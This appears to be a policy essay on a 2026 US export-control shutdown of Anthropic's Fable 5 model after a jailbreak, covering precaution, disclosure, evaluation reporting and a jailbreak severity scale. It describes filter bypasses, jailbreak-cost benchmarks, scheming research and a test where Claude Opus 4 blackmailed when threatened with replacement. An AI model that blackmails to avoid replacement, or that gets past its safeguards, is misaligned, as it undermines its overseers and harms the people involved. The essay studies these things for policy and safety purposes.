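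The Fable 5 order had few of the advantages of a rule. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that officials acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. As under a standard, Anthropic could not know beforehand what would count as too dangerous, yet the order affected its customers as broadly as a simple rule would.

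### Precaution when harm cannot be undone

A pause is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares precaution to buying an option. When harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they can accept a limited loss now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Releasing an open-weight model fits this description well, since nobody can recall the model afterward.

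Sunstein's separate argument about catastrophes is based partly on people's failure to grasp the expected value of enormous losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths equals 10,000 expected deaths, yet many people treat such a small probability as zero.

*The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) argues that precaution does not always favour regulation. It calls the weakest version of the precautionary principle sensible, which is that a lack of decisive evidence should not by itself stop a government from acting. It objects to stronger versions, which demand regulation wherever there is a possible danger, because regulation creates dangers too. A regulator who applied them consistently would have to forbid both the activity and the ban on it.

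This objection is weak against the proposed ban on mirror bacteria, since hardly anyone loses much by not making them. It is stronger in cybersecurity. Leaving Fable 5 online might have helped an attacker break into a hospital, but taking it offline might also have led to a break-in by leaving a security flaw unfixed. Neither break-in could be undone, so precaution alone cannot settle the matter without some estimate of which was more likely.

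### The powers and testers a government has

Officials also have to work with the laws that exist. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the administration had used export controls although "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*). If he is right, officials meant to cut off American users, and the nationality rule was the fastest way to do it.

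Transformer cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for a short blanket pause. But when the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited steps taken with Anthropic to reduce the model's risks, and did not publicly claim that the government's systems were now safer.

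An official who sees an urgent danger and has only one usable power can reasonably use it. Each further use is harder to justify, because a government that expects to need such a power again can ask the legislature for a better one. AI Village, a group that helped draft the security professionals' open letter, took a similar position in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), accepting that states have a right to regulate their companies but asking for a more grounded and transparent process.

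A precise rule also needs people who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. CAISI, the American testing unit, still has no permanent director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise now. A shortage of testers is some justification for a blunt restriction in an emergency, but a much weaker one if the government is making the shortage worse.

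### Defenders lose tools

A restriction on a dual-use tool takes it from the people who repair software as well as from attackers. There is good evidence that the tools in question were useful for repairs. Scientific American reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single release. Earlier, the weaker Opus 4.6 had helped it find 22 security-sensitive bugs for another release. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so these counts don't measure how much the models differ.

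Even the ability that seems to have alarmed the White House has a defensive use. Fable 5 could write a *proof of concept*, which is code that demonstrates how a flaw works. Attackers can build on such code, but security teams also use it to learn how to protect their systems, as Alex Stamos told Axios. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos this way to check whether weaknesses in its own live code were exploitable.

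Swire argues that a restriction on foreigners can also harm Americans. An American bank exchanges money and data with European banks, and an intruder who gets into one of them may then reach its partners.

The extent of the June order's harm to defenders is much less certain, because nobody has counted the repairs it delayed. The best measurements of how much security rules hinder protective research come from biology, where the same amount of funding produced fewer papers on anthrax and Ebola after the select-agent rules tightened.

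The order may have longer-lasting effects. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports fears that American companies will now hesitate to build tools that find and fix flaws. Stamos said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He was speaking four days after the order, and the department dropped it two weeks later, so the precedent is weaker than he feared. But the stricter filter on Fable 5 blocks more ordinary debugging than the old one did, which supports part of his prediction.

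### Activity moves beyond the rule

People who lose one product may switch to another, perhaps one from a country where the rule doesn't apply. For AI models, alternatives arrived quickly. On July 16, 2026, five weeks after Fable 5 launched, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight language model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between Chinese and American models.

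The gap was wider in hacking. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, British and American government testers gave the model a 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so this test alone isn't enough to determine how far it trailed Mythos Preview. The American standards institute published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), even though the White House had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations.

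The British AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even so, the institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moonshot's next model shows how little one developer's restraint may achieve. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

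| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. A would-be attacker who found it too weak could download DeepSeek's model or try to restore the missing skills with further training, because an American order that names an American product affects neither option.

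Users can also get more out of weaker models by improving the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a company in Prague used a better harness to reproduce Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller and cheaper model. Building a harness doesn't require a data centre, so training-compute thresholds and chip controls don't restrict it.

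All this shows that people had alternatives, but not that the June order made them switch. Moonshot could hardly have developed Kimi K3 from scratch in the five weeks after Fable 5's launch, and nobody has published figures on how many users switched because of the shutdown. Any such shift takes years, but two experts have given their opinions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American he feared that Chinese companies would capture the market. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, Andrew Ng, who founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, writes that the episode is pushing businesses and states to move faster to secure AI that nobody else can switch off.

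Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, however, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on Fable's best outputs. If that is true, access to a closed model helped create its open competitor, and tighter control over who uses such models could slow the spread of their abilities. Anthropic already barred users in China, so the accusation suggests that its checks were too weak. That is a stronger reason to improve customer checks than to shut the model down.

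### People stop testing or reporting

People may prefer not to find problems if a finding can lead to a ban. In *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (2026), Jordan Arel suggests that the government may have been punishing Anthropic for warning officials about its own models. Arel describes the post as low-confidence thoughts, written quickly. The timing fits this explanation, since Anthropic's warnings in April made Mythos look dangerous, but it also fits the other explanations for the government's order.

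The people who reported the bypass suffered no penalty. Amazon was one of them, and CyberScoop mentions another security researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Formal reporting also increased afterwards. Anthropic promised the government faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and Longer Ramblings' *Fables* adds that Anthropic agreed to set up a channel for outside researchers with HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws. Other developers may still have quietly decided to test less, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

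A company has little reason to avoid looking for a flaw in its model if it expects outsiders to find it within days, and a heavy penalty may even make it search harder before launch. The incentive not to look is much stronger when only the company's own staff can use the model, so the risk that flaws go unreported is greatest for internal models, which outsiders know least about.

The evidence from older cases is somewhat better. Katie Moussouris described self-censorship among security researchers after the 2013 export controls, though she gave no numbers. The penalties in the July 2026 pathogen policy may discourage experiments as well as encourage reporting, but the policy is too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

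### False assurance

A visible rule may persuade people that somebody has dealt with a danger. Longer Ramblings points out that the government's vetting of new models covers only those a company plans to release. A developer could avoid scrutiny by keeping its most powerful system for internal use. Meanwhile, the public sees the government approving new products and assumes it is watching the most dangerous systems. Longer Ramblings still expresses cautious optimism about vetting, because it puts capable models in front of officials, who may then understand the danger better.

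The false-assurance objection requires both that a rule has gaps and that someone relaxed because the rule existed. Federal vetting does leave out open-weight models, and California's law did not apply when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. But there is no evidence that anyone relaxed because of either rule, and California's officials began strengthening theirs within months of the hack. False assurance is the most speculative of the four objections, though secrecy makes it more likely because people can't check their beliefs about what a secret rule covers.

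### A two-month pause or a year of drafting

Here is an example with invented numbers. A new AI tool finds software flaws. Attackers who use it cause $100 million of damage a month, and defenders who use it prevent $40 million a month. After 18 months, equally good tools will be available everywhere and no rule will make any difference.

The government can order everyone to stop using the tool for two months, which blocks 80% of the attackers' damage. Or it can spend a year writing a narrow rule, leaving the tool unrestricted in the meantime. The narrow rule blocks 60% of the damage and costs defenders only $5 million a month.

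- The pause is worth 2 × ($80 million − $40 million) = $80 million.
- The narrow rule is worth 6 × ($60 million − $5 million) = $330 million, since it applies only for the last six months.

The narrow rule wins easily, but the answer is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Pause | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $80 million | $330 million |
| An equally good open-weight model appears after six months | $80 million | $0 |
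| Attackers already have similar tools, so the pause blocks 30% of the damage and the narrow rule 22.5% | −$20 million | $105 million |
| The first two months also carry a 1% chance of a $50 billion attack, which the pause would prevent | $580 million | $330 million |

In the open-weight case, the narrow rule arrives too late to control anything. In the last case, a small chance of a very large loss outweighs everything else, and the pause is the better choice as long as that chance is above 0.5% ($250 million ÷ $50 billion).

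The gap of four to seven months between closed and open models suggests that a year of drafting would have been too slow for Fable 5. But the shutdown blocked very little if Anthropic's tests of the bypass are a fair guide. The administration had other abilities in mind, so it and Anthropic were in effect using different rows of the table.

The pause prevents the large attack only if someone uses the two months to repair the flaws the attack would exploit. Otherwise the pause just delays it. A blanket pause makes those repairs harder because it takes the tool away from the people doing them.

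A government can also do both, for a total of $410 million under the first set of assumptions. But a pause may remove the pressure to finish the narrow rule. President Trump's order on gain-of-function research promised a replacement policy within months, but the policy took more than fourteen months. Suppose attackers find substitutes after two months, and the pause then blocks only 30% of the damage. Each further month would lose $10 million, and eight such months would erase the original gain.

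### How to limit the damage

An expiry date guards against this kind of drift. The flu researchers' voluntary moratorium of 2012 began with a 60-day limit, so they had to decide openly whether to extend it. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security put a temporary export control on software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The control lapses after a year unless the bureau renews it. The bureau renewed it more than once, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a control will end. But it does require officials to decide whether to continue the control, which the open-ended suspension of pathogen projects did not.

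When an agency states its reasons, other people can find its mistakes. The bureau published its 2015 draft on intrusion software, and the government withdrew it after engineers objected. Nobody outside the administration could correct the White House's testing framework in the same way, because it had not been released, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to an unexplained restriction. Even an agency with a secret to protect can state what the company would have to change.

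Exempting defenders addresses the largest cost in the invented example. If defenders could keep the tool during the two-month pause, the pause's value would double to $160 million. Some attackers would exploit the exemption, but it would still be worthwhile unless they reduced the share of damage blocked from 80% to 40%. The 2017 revision of the intrusion-software controls exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and Lutnick's letter of June 26 restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations. A list of approved names is quick to write and hard to cheat, but it favours large organisations that officials have heard of. A small security firm or the volunteer maintainer of a widely used program needs a way to apply.

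Appeals have to move as quickly as the restrictions they challenge take effect. The EU's AI Act lets a developer argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold. That process works for a lasting duty but would be little use against an emergency order. The department lifted the Fable 5 controls before any judge had ruled on them. If officials outside the department had been required to review the order within, say, 72 hours, it could still have taken effect at once, and someone would have had a chance to question its breadth.

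Officials can compare a restriction with what happened under it. The US government did so when it divided its list of select agents by risk, and California's SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on whether its definitions still fit. Such reviews depend on records kept from the first day. The Commerce Department could have asked the security teams that lost access to Fable 5 to log the repairs they had to postpone, which would have given it some idea of the harm from 18 days without the model.

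## What researchers owe when they report dangerous capabilities

Governments can add expiry dates and exemptions to a restriction, but they usually learn of the danger from the researchers who tested for it. Those researchers choose what to test, when a result is strong enough to announce, and how to word the announcement. Philosophers of science have long debated whether the consequences of being wrong should influence such choices.

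### The cost of being wrong

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because an error about the drug could kill people. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

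Suppose that a false alarm about an AI model would do harm *F* and a missed danger would do harm *M*. Testers who put the probability of danger at *p*, and want to keep the expected harm low, should raise the alarm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous capability is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, researchers should warn about it when they think the probability that it exists is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, they should wait until the probability is above 50%. Two teams that both estimate 20% could therefore publish opposite conclusions because they weigh the errors differently, even if they agree about the evidence.

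Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid this by reporting only the probability and leaving the decision to whoever uses it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 20% has still accepted that the evidence supports that figure, and could be wrong about it.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas added that many of the judgements come before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examining the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours, so somebody had to decide how to treat the borderline slides. AI testers make similar decisions when an exploit works only half the time, or when a chatbot's instructions are correct except for one step.

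Douglas also argues that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but are no reason to believe the result. A biosecurity researcher may publish an early warning because a pandemic would be terrible, but the harm a pandemic would do is not evidence that one is likely.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful, even if nobody can follow it fully. In 2025, some developers added protections because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. They had in effect chosen a low threshold for acting. That was defensible, but an official who hears only that a company found the protections necessary will assume that the probability was high. If testers state the probability and the threshold separately, the official can accept their probability and apply a different threshold.

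### Advocating a policy or laying out options

Once testers have a result, they must also decide whether to recommend a response. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes two ways of advising in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice to a preferred policy. An *honest broker* sets out the available policies and what the evidence implies for each, and leaves the choice to officials. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which a scientist promotes a policy while claiming to report only the science.

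He also describes when facts are enough to settle a decision. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading. In a dispute over abortion, more facts won't produce agreement, because people disagree about values. The warning about mirror bacteria was close to the tornado case, since almost nobody had a use for the bacteria. The dispute over open-weight AI models is closer to the abortion case, because people weigh free publication, corporate power and catastrophic risk differently.

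The 38 scientists who warned about mirror life openly advocated a ban, gave their reasons and said what would change their minds. The MIT classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemics combined the roles of researcher and advocate less successfully. Its abstract made a confident prediction that an hour of conversation could not support, then proposed policies that depended on it.

Brokering policy options is hard because choosing which ones to list is also a judgement. A virologist may know little about export law and should not have to draft it, but does know which policies the experiment would *not* support and can say so in one sentence. A virologist would have needed no legal expertise to write, "These results concern two strains of flu and provide no evidence about work on tuberculosis."

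### What a good report contains

Companies often publish too little for anyone to judge a warning or a reassurance. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of the seven companies it assessed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. One of its reviewers complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that connects a test to a risk, including the test's limitations. STREAM, the 28-item standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for that reasoning.

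Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, make a simpler demand in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They want companies to report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. To show why, the team tested four models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger the models' filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

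| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A reader who saw only the middle column would think GPT-4o and o1 equally worrying, but the last column alone would make o1 look as harmless as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Together, the columns also point to different remedies. GPT-4o needed better safeguards, while o1 already refused most requests, so the main task was to keep thieves from stealing its weights and removing its safeguards.

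The models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, and exam questions are weak evidence of whether somebody could make a weapon. The reasons for reporting both results do not depend on the scores.

When researchers report that safeguards held, they also need to report how hard the testers tried to break them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later FAR.AI paper, compares a random search for universal jailbreaks with a search guided by experts. The expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many in the two models that proved vulnerable, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding no universal jailbreaks is therefore much stronger evidence after an expert-guided search than after a random one.

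Christopher Summerfield and colleagues object to loose description in another area, research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. At the time, researchers reported striking anecdotes of apes combining signs creatively. But when Herbert Terrace's team studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, they found he was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

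Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same habits in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory, and the use of words such as "wants" or "pretends" when the experiment should test whether they apply. They do not conclude that models cannot scheme or that the subject is unimportant.

Their criticism suggests that a result like the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 should be checked against a control that keeps the same emails but removes the threat of replacement. If blackmail became rare, the threat would be part of the cause. If it stayed common, the model might be completing a story in which an affair and incriminating emails lead to blackmail. Although the word "scheming" covers both cases, they call for different responses.

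### One finding, three summaries

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly divide 120 people with basic programming skills into four groups of 30. Each person has four hours to take control of a test computer that lacks recent security updates.

| Tools | People who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Search engine and standard security software | 6 (20%) |
| The same, plus an open-weight model already available | 11 (37%) |
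| The same, plus a new model with safeguards off | 12 (40%) |
| The same, plus the new model with safeguards on | 7 (23%) |

A newspaper could report this as "New AI doubles hackers' success rate", since 40% is twice 20%. The company could answer with "Trial finds no significant help for hackers", which is also accurate because the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, which includes zero. Each headline would mislead officials in a different way.

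A more useful summary is only a little longer:

> With its safeguards off, the new model may have helped beginners break into an outdated test computer. Of the 30 who used it, 12 succeeded, compared with 6 of 30 who used a search engine and standard software, but the trial was too small for us to be sure that the model helped. Beginners did almost as well with an open-weight model that anyone can download (11 of 30). With the new model's safeguards on, we saw little sign that it helped (7 of 30). We did not test experts, jailbreaks or well-defended systems. The results support installing security updates, keeping the safeguards and running a larger trial. They do not support withdrawing the new model, but a large advantage on harder targets would change that.

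The comparison with the older open-weight model changes the policy conclusion most. The new model looks dangerous compared with a search engine, but taking it away would still leave attackers with an open-weight model that seems nearly as good. The gap between the two models is also uncertain, with an interval that runs from about 21 points in the older model's favour to 28 in the new one's.

The last two sentences of the summary suggest how broad the response should be. Most published evaluations include nothing similar, so officials have to work out on their own how widely a result applies. Researchers may worry that suggesting a scope goes beyond their role, but they are the most likely to know that a result on outdated machines is weak evidence about a bank's systems.

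### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A summary of one finding does not help an official compare it with the next. Software engineers have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10, but nobody had an equivalent for jailbreaks when Amazon's researchers bypassed the filters on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Export controls followed, and two weeks later the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the exact severity of the bypass "remains contested".

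On June 30, as the controls ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how severe a jailbreak is. It was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A fuller draft followed in early July, according to SecurityBrief UK. It rates each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical").

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
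|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

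Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise this level but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if the model's output has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

In its draft, Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the baseline moves. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a common piece of Java software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

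Amazon's finding would probably also have been rated CJS-0 under this method, because weaker models reproduced it in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic did not publish a score for it. A rating might have helped on the afternoon of June 12 by focusing both sides on whether other models could do the same, which they could have tested within hours.

A severity score for the Fable 5 jailbreak might also have changed nothing. Officials who feared what else the jailbreak could unlock would have disputed a score based only on the outputs Amazon had obtained. And if the government was acting on suspicions about who had access to Mythos 5, the severity of a Fable 5 jailbreak was irrelevant.

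The draft has its own problem. It adds the scores, so the other three criteria can outweigh capability gain. Here are two invented jailbreaks, scored assuming that every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public trick that helps beginners slightly with many tasks | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
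| A secret method that gives experts a large advantage on a few targets | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The public trick gets more than twice the score of the secret method. That may be right if millions of people use the trick, but an intelligence agency would worry more about the secret method. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the secret method's score, but not to lower the trick's. One remedy would be to cap the level at the score for capability gain, so that a trick scoring 1 on capability gain could never exceed CJS-1.

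Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in yes-or-no scoring. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on AI agents by the worst action the agent took. In one test, a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero still let an agent share information it should not have. The paper also used a panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with its fixed scoring rules but tended to miss chains of actions that grew steadily worse. A grading scale therefore also needs checks on the graders.

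Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. By November the effort had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating. Its main criteria are capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three in the June proposal.

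The scale is still a proposal from companies whose products it would grade, and the July draft covers only cybersecurity. The scale also doesn't specify what a government should do at each level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. An official could then look up the response to a level-2 finding before anyone reports one.

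### Did Anthropic invite the controls?

The export controls also set off an argument about how Anthropic had talked about its own models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the company of keeping a consumer product online at the expense of safety. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he found this inconsistent in a company that presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos was a weapon, a way to operate it could hardly be minor.

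*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes a policy framework that Anthropic published on June 10, two days before the order. The company asked for governments to be able to block models after an independent assessment, which is different from asking for an unexplained order with a 90-minute deadline.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length that a company that supports some regulation need not accept every regulation. He compared the opposite view to telling people who complained of a cold house that they cannot object when somebody burns it down. He was equally scornful of those who thought Anthropic should have kept quiet. He thought the government should base its response on whether the models are dangerous, and should not punish a company for saying that they are.

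Mowshowitz is right that supporting a policy does not mean supporting every version of it. But officials had learned much of what they knew about Mythos from Anthropic, so its descriptions probably affected how they interpreted the news of a bypass. Being part of the cause does not make the warnings a mistake, because a company that truthfully tells a government about a dangerous capability wants it to react. The warnings should be judged on their accuracy, and the British government's tests largely confirmed their central claim. The word "weapon" may have been Sacks's own rather than Anthropic's.

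A better criticism of Anthropic's position is that a developer profits from seeming both powerful and safe. A warning that a model can break into almost anything also advertises the model, and a claim that its safeguards are excellent reassures buyers. Anthropic's June 30 announcement does both within two paragraphs. It describes Mythos 5 as able to find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model", then says Fable 5 offers no unique offensive abilities because of its safeguards.

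The Next Web compared Anthropic's warnings with its business decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, saying that competitors were moving ahead quickly. On June 1 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, on June 5 it called for a coordinated slowdown, and on June 9 it released Fable 5.

None of this shows the warnings were false. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, which is some evidence of sincerity, and a company that believed its own warnings might still want to raise money. Outsiders cannot tell a sincere warning from an advertisement by its wording. They can learn more from whether the company lets someone without a stake run the tests and publish the results, including unflattering ones. The British institute did this for Mythos Preview, but its American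 counterpart was not free to do the same in June.

### Understating the danger

If loud warnings bring restrictions, a company may decide to say less about the dangers it finds. Companies produce much of the evidence on AI and choose what to publish. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy, but argue that governments will neglect real dangers if they demand strong evidence of harm before doing anything. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades calling for more research while people went on dying from smoking.

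One proposal is for governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risk assessments, give outside auditors access and protect whistleblowers. These rules impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, so they need less proof than a ban does. The argument supports laws like California's SB 53 much better than it supports an emergency order. It does not specify how much evidence should be enough for a restriction once the reports start to arrive.

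Understatement can be hard to spot because each sentence may be true. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in malicious users' abilities from Llama 3.1, and Bowen and colleagues objected that Meta gave no details. A weak test can easily produce such a finding. In the invented trial above, a comparison of two groups of 30 people would miss a true rise from 20% to 40% about six times in ten. The researchers would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

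A tester who reports no effect should also report how large an effect the test could have missed. Companies that set their thresholds in advance have less room to explain away a bad result. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

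Some safety scores can also make a weak product look good. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, recommends reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is automatically safe.

Exaggeration is easier to correct than understatement. Critics can read an exaggerated warning and check its citations, as 1a3orn did with the policy papers on open models, but they won't know to look for a result that a company left out. That is a reason to apply legal duties to disclosure first and leave most exaggeration to critics. The November proposal for hazard levels includes penalties for companies that hide known risks.

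### Whom to tell, and how much

A researcher with a dangerous finding should normally tell those who can fix it before telling the public, as the Microsoft team did with DNA suppliers. This is often difficult for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Some programmes require a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers often cannot be sure that a company won't take legal action against them. The company that receives the report also has an incentive to play down the flaw's severity.

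AI Frontiers views more favorably the channel Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the controls. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a researcher bound to secrecy by one company could not warn the others. But the channel pays nothing and does not cover chemical or biological jailbreaks.

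Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable 5 bypass promptly, but officials then heard about it by word of mouth from Amazon's chief executive. Researchers cannot control what a chief executive says on the phone, but they can write a page giving the baseline, conditions and limits of the result, and ask the executive to send it to officials. When a finding may lead to government action, researchers should also let at least one independent expert read the full report. Anthropic chose the expert in June, but the company whose product is at issue should not make that choice.

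Researchers can report a dangerous capability without publishing the details needed to reproduce it. MLCommons publishes the methods and findings of its jailbreak benchmark but withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates and code, and reserves the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Ordinary readers are somewhat less able to check the results as a result, but they still have far more to work with than they did from Anthropic's 2023 testimony on biological weapons.

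### What officials and journalists owe

Even a perfect report can lead to a bad rule. Researchers do not choose the legal instrument, and asking them to predict every misuse of their work would give them a reason to publish nothing. The person who signs an order is responsible for finding out what the evidence supports.

An official who hears of a dangerous capability should ask for the written finding and have somebody competent read it. The official should then ask what the model's users could do without it. If the danger cannot wait for an answer, the official can act first, but should make that comparison within days and change the order if the result calls for it. The order should cite the finding it is based on.

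Officials should also test competing products before they restrict only one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July, under identical conditions, FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's filters by then, so the results do not show how the four models would have compared on June 12, but they suggest that a government worried about jailbreaks in general would have had reason to examine other companies' models too.

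A company can plan for a rule only if it knows the criteria. The White House's testing framework is still largely secret, so researchers who want to supply useful evidence also have to guess what officials are looking for.

Journalists have less power than officials but reach far more people. On August 1 the Russian site SecurityLab covered FAR.AI's leaderboard under the headline *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"; Antipov, 2026). FAR.AI had measured what it would cost an attacker to get past a model's safeguards, not the price of a working bomb design, and most of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon lies in getting the material.

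American outlets also omit the conditions under which results were obtained. In the summary of *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, a Fox Business article (Revell, 2026), a senior Anthropic researcher warns that models can "hack systems, blackmail users and attempt self-improvement". The best-known blackmail result came from a fictional scenario, so a reader who worries that a chatbot will blackmail them has been misled.

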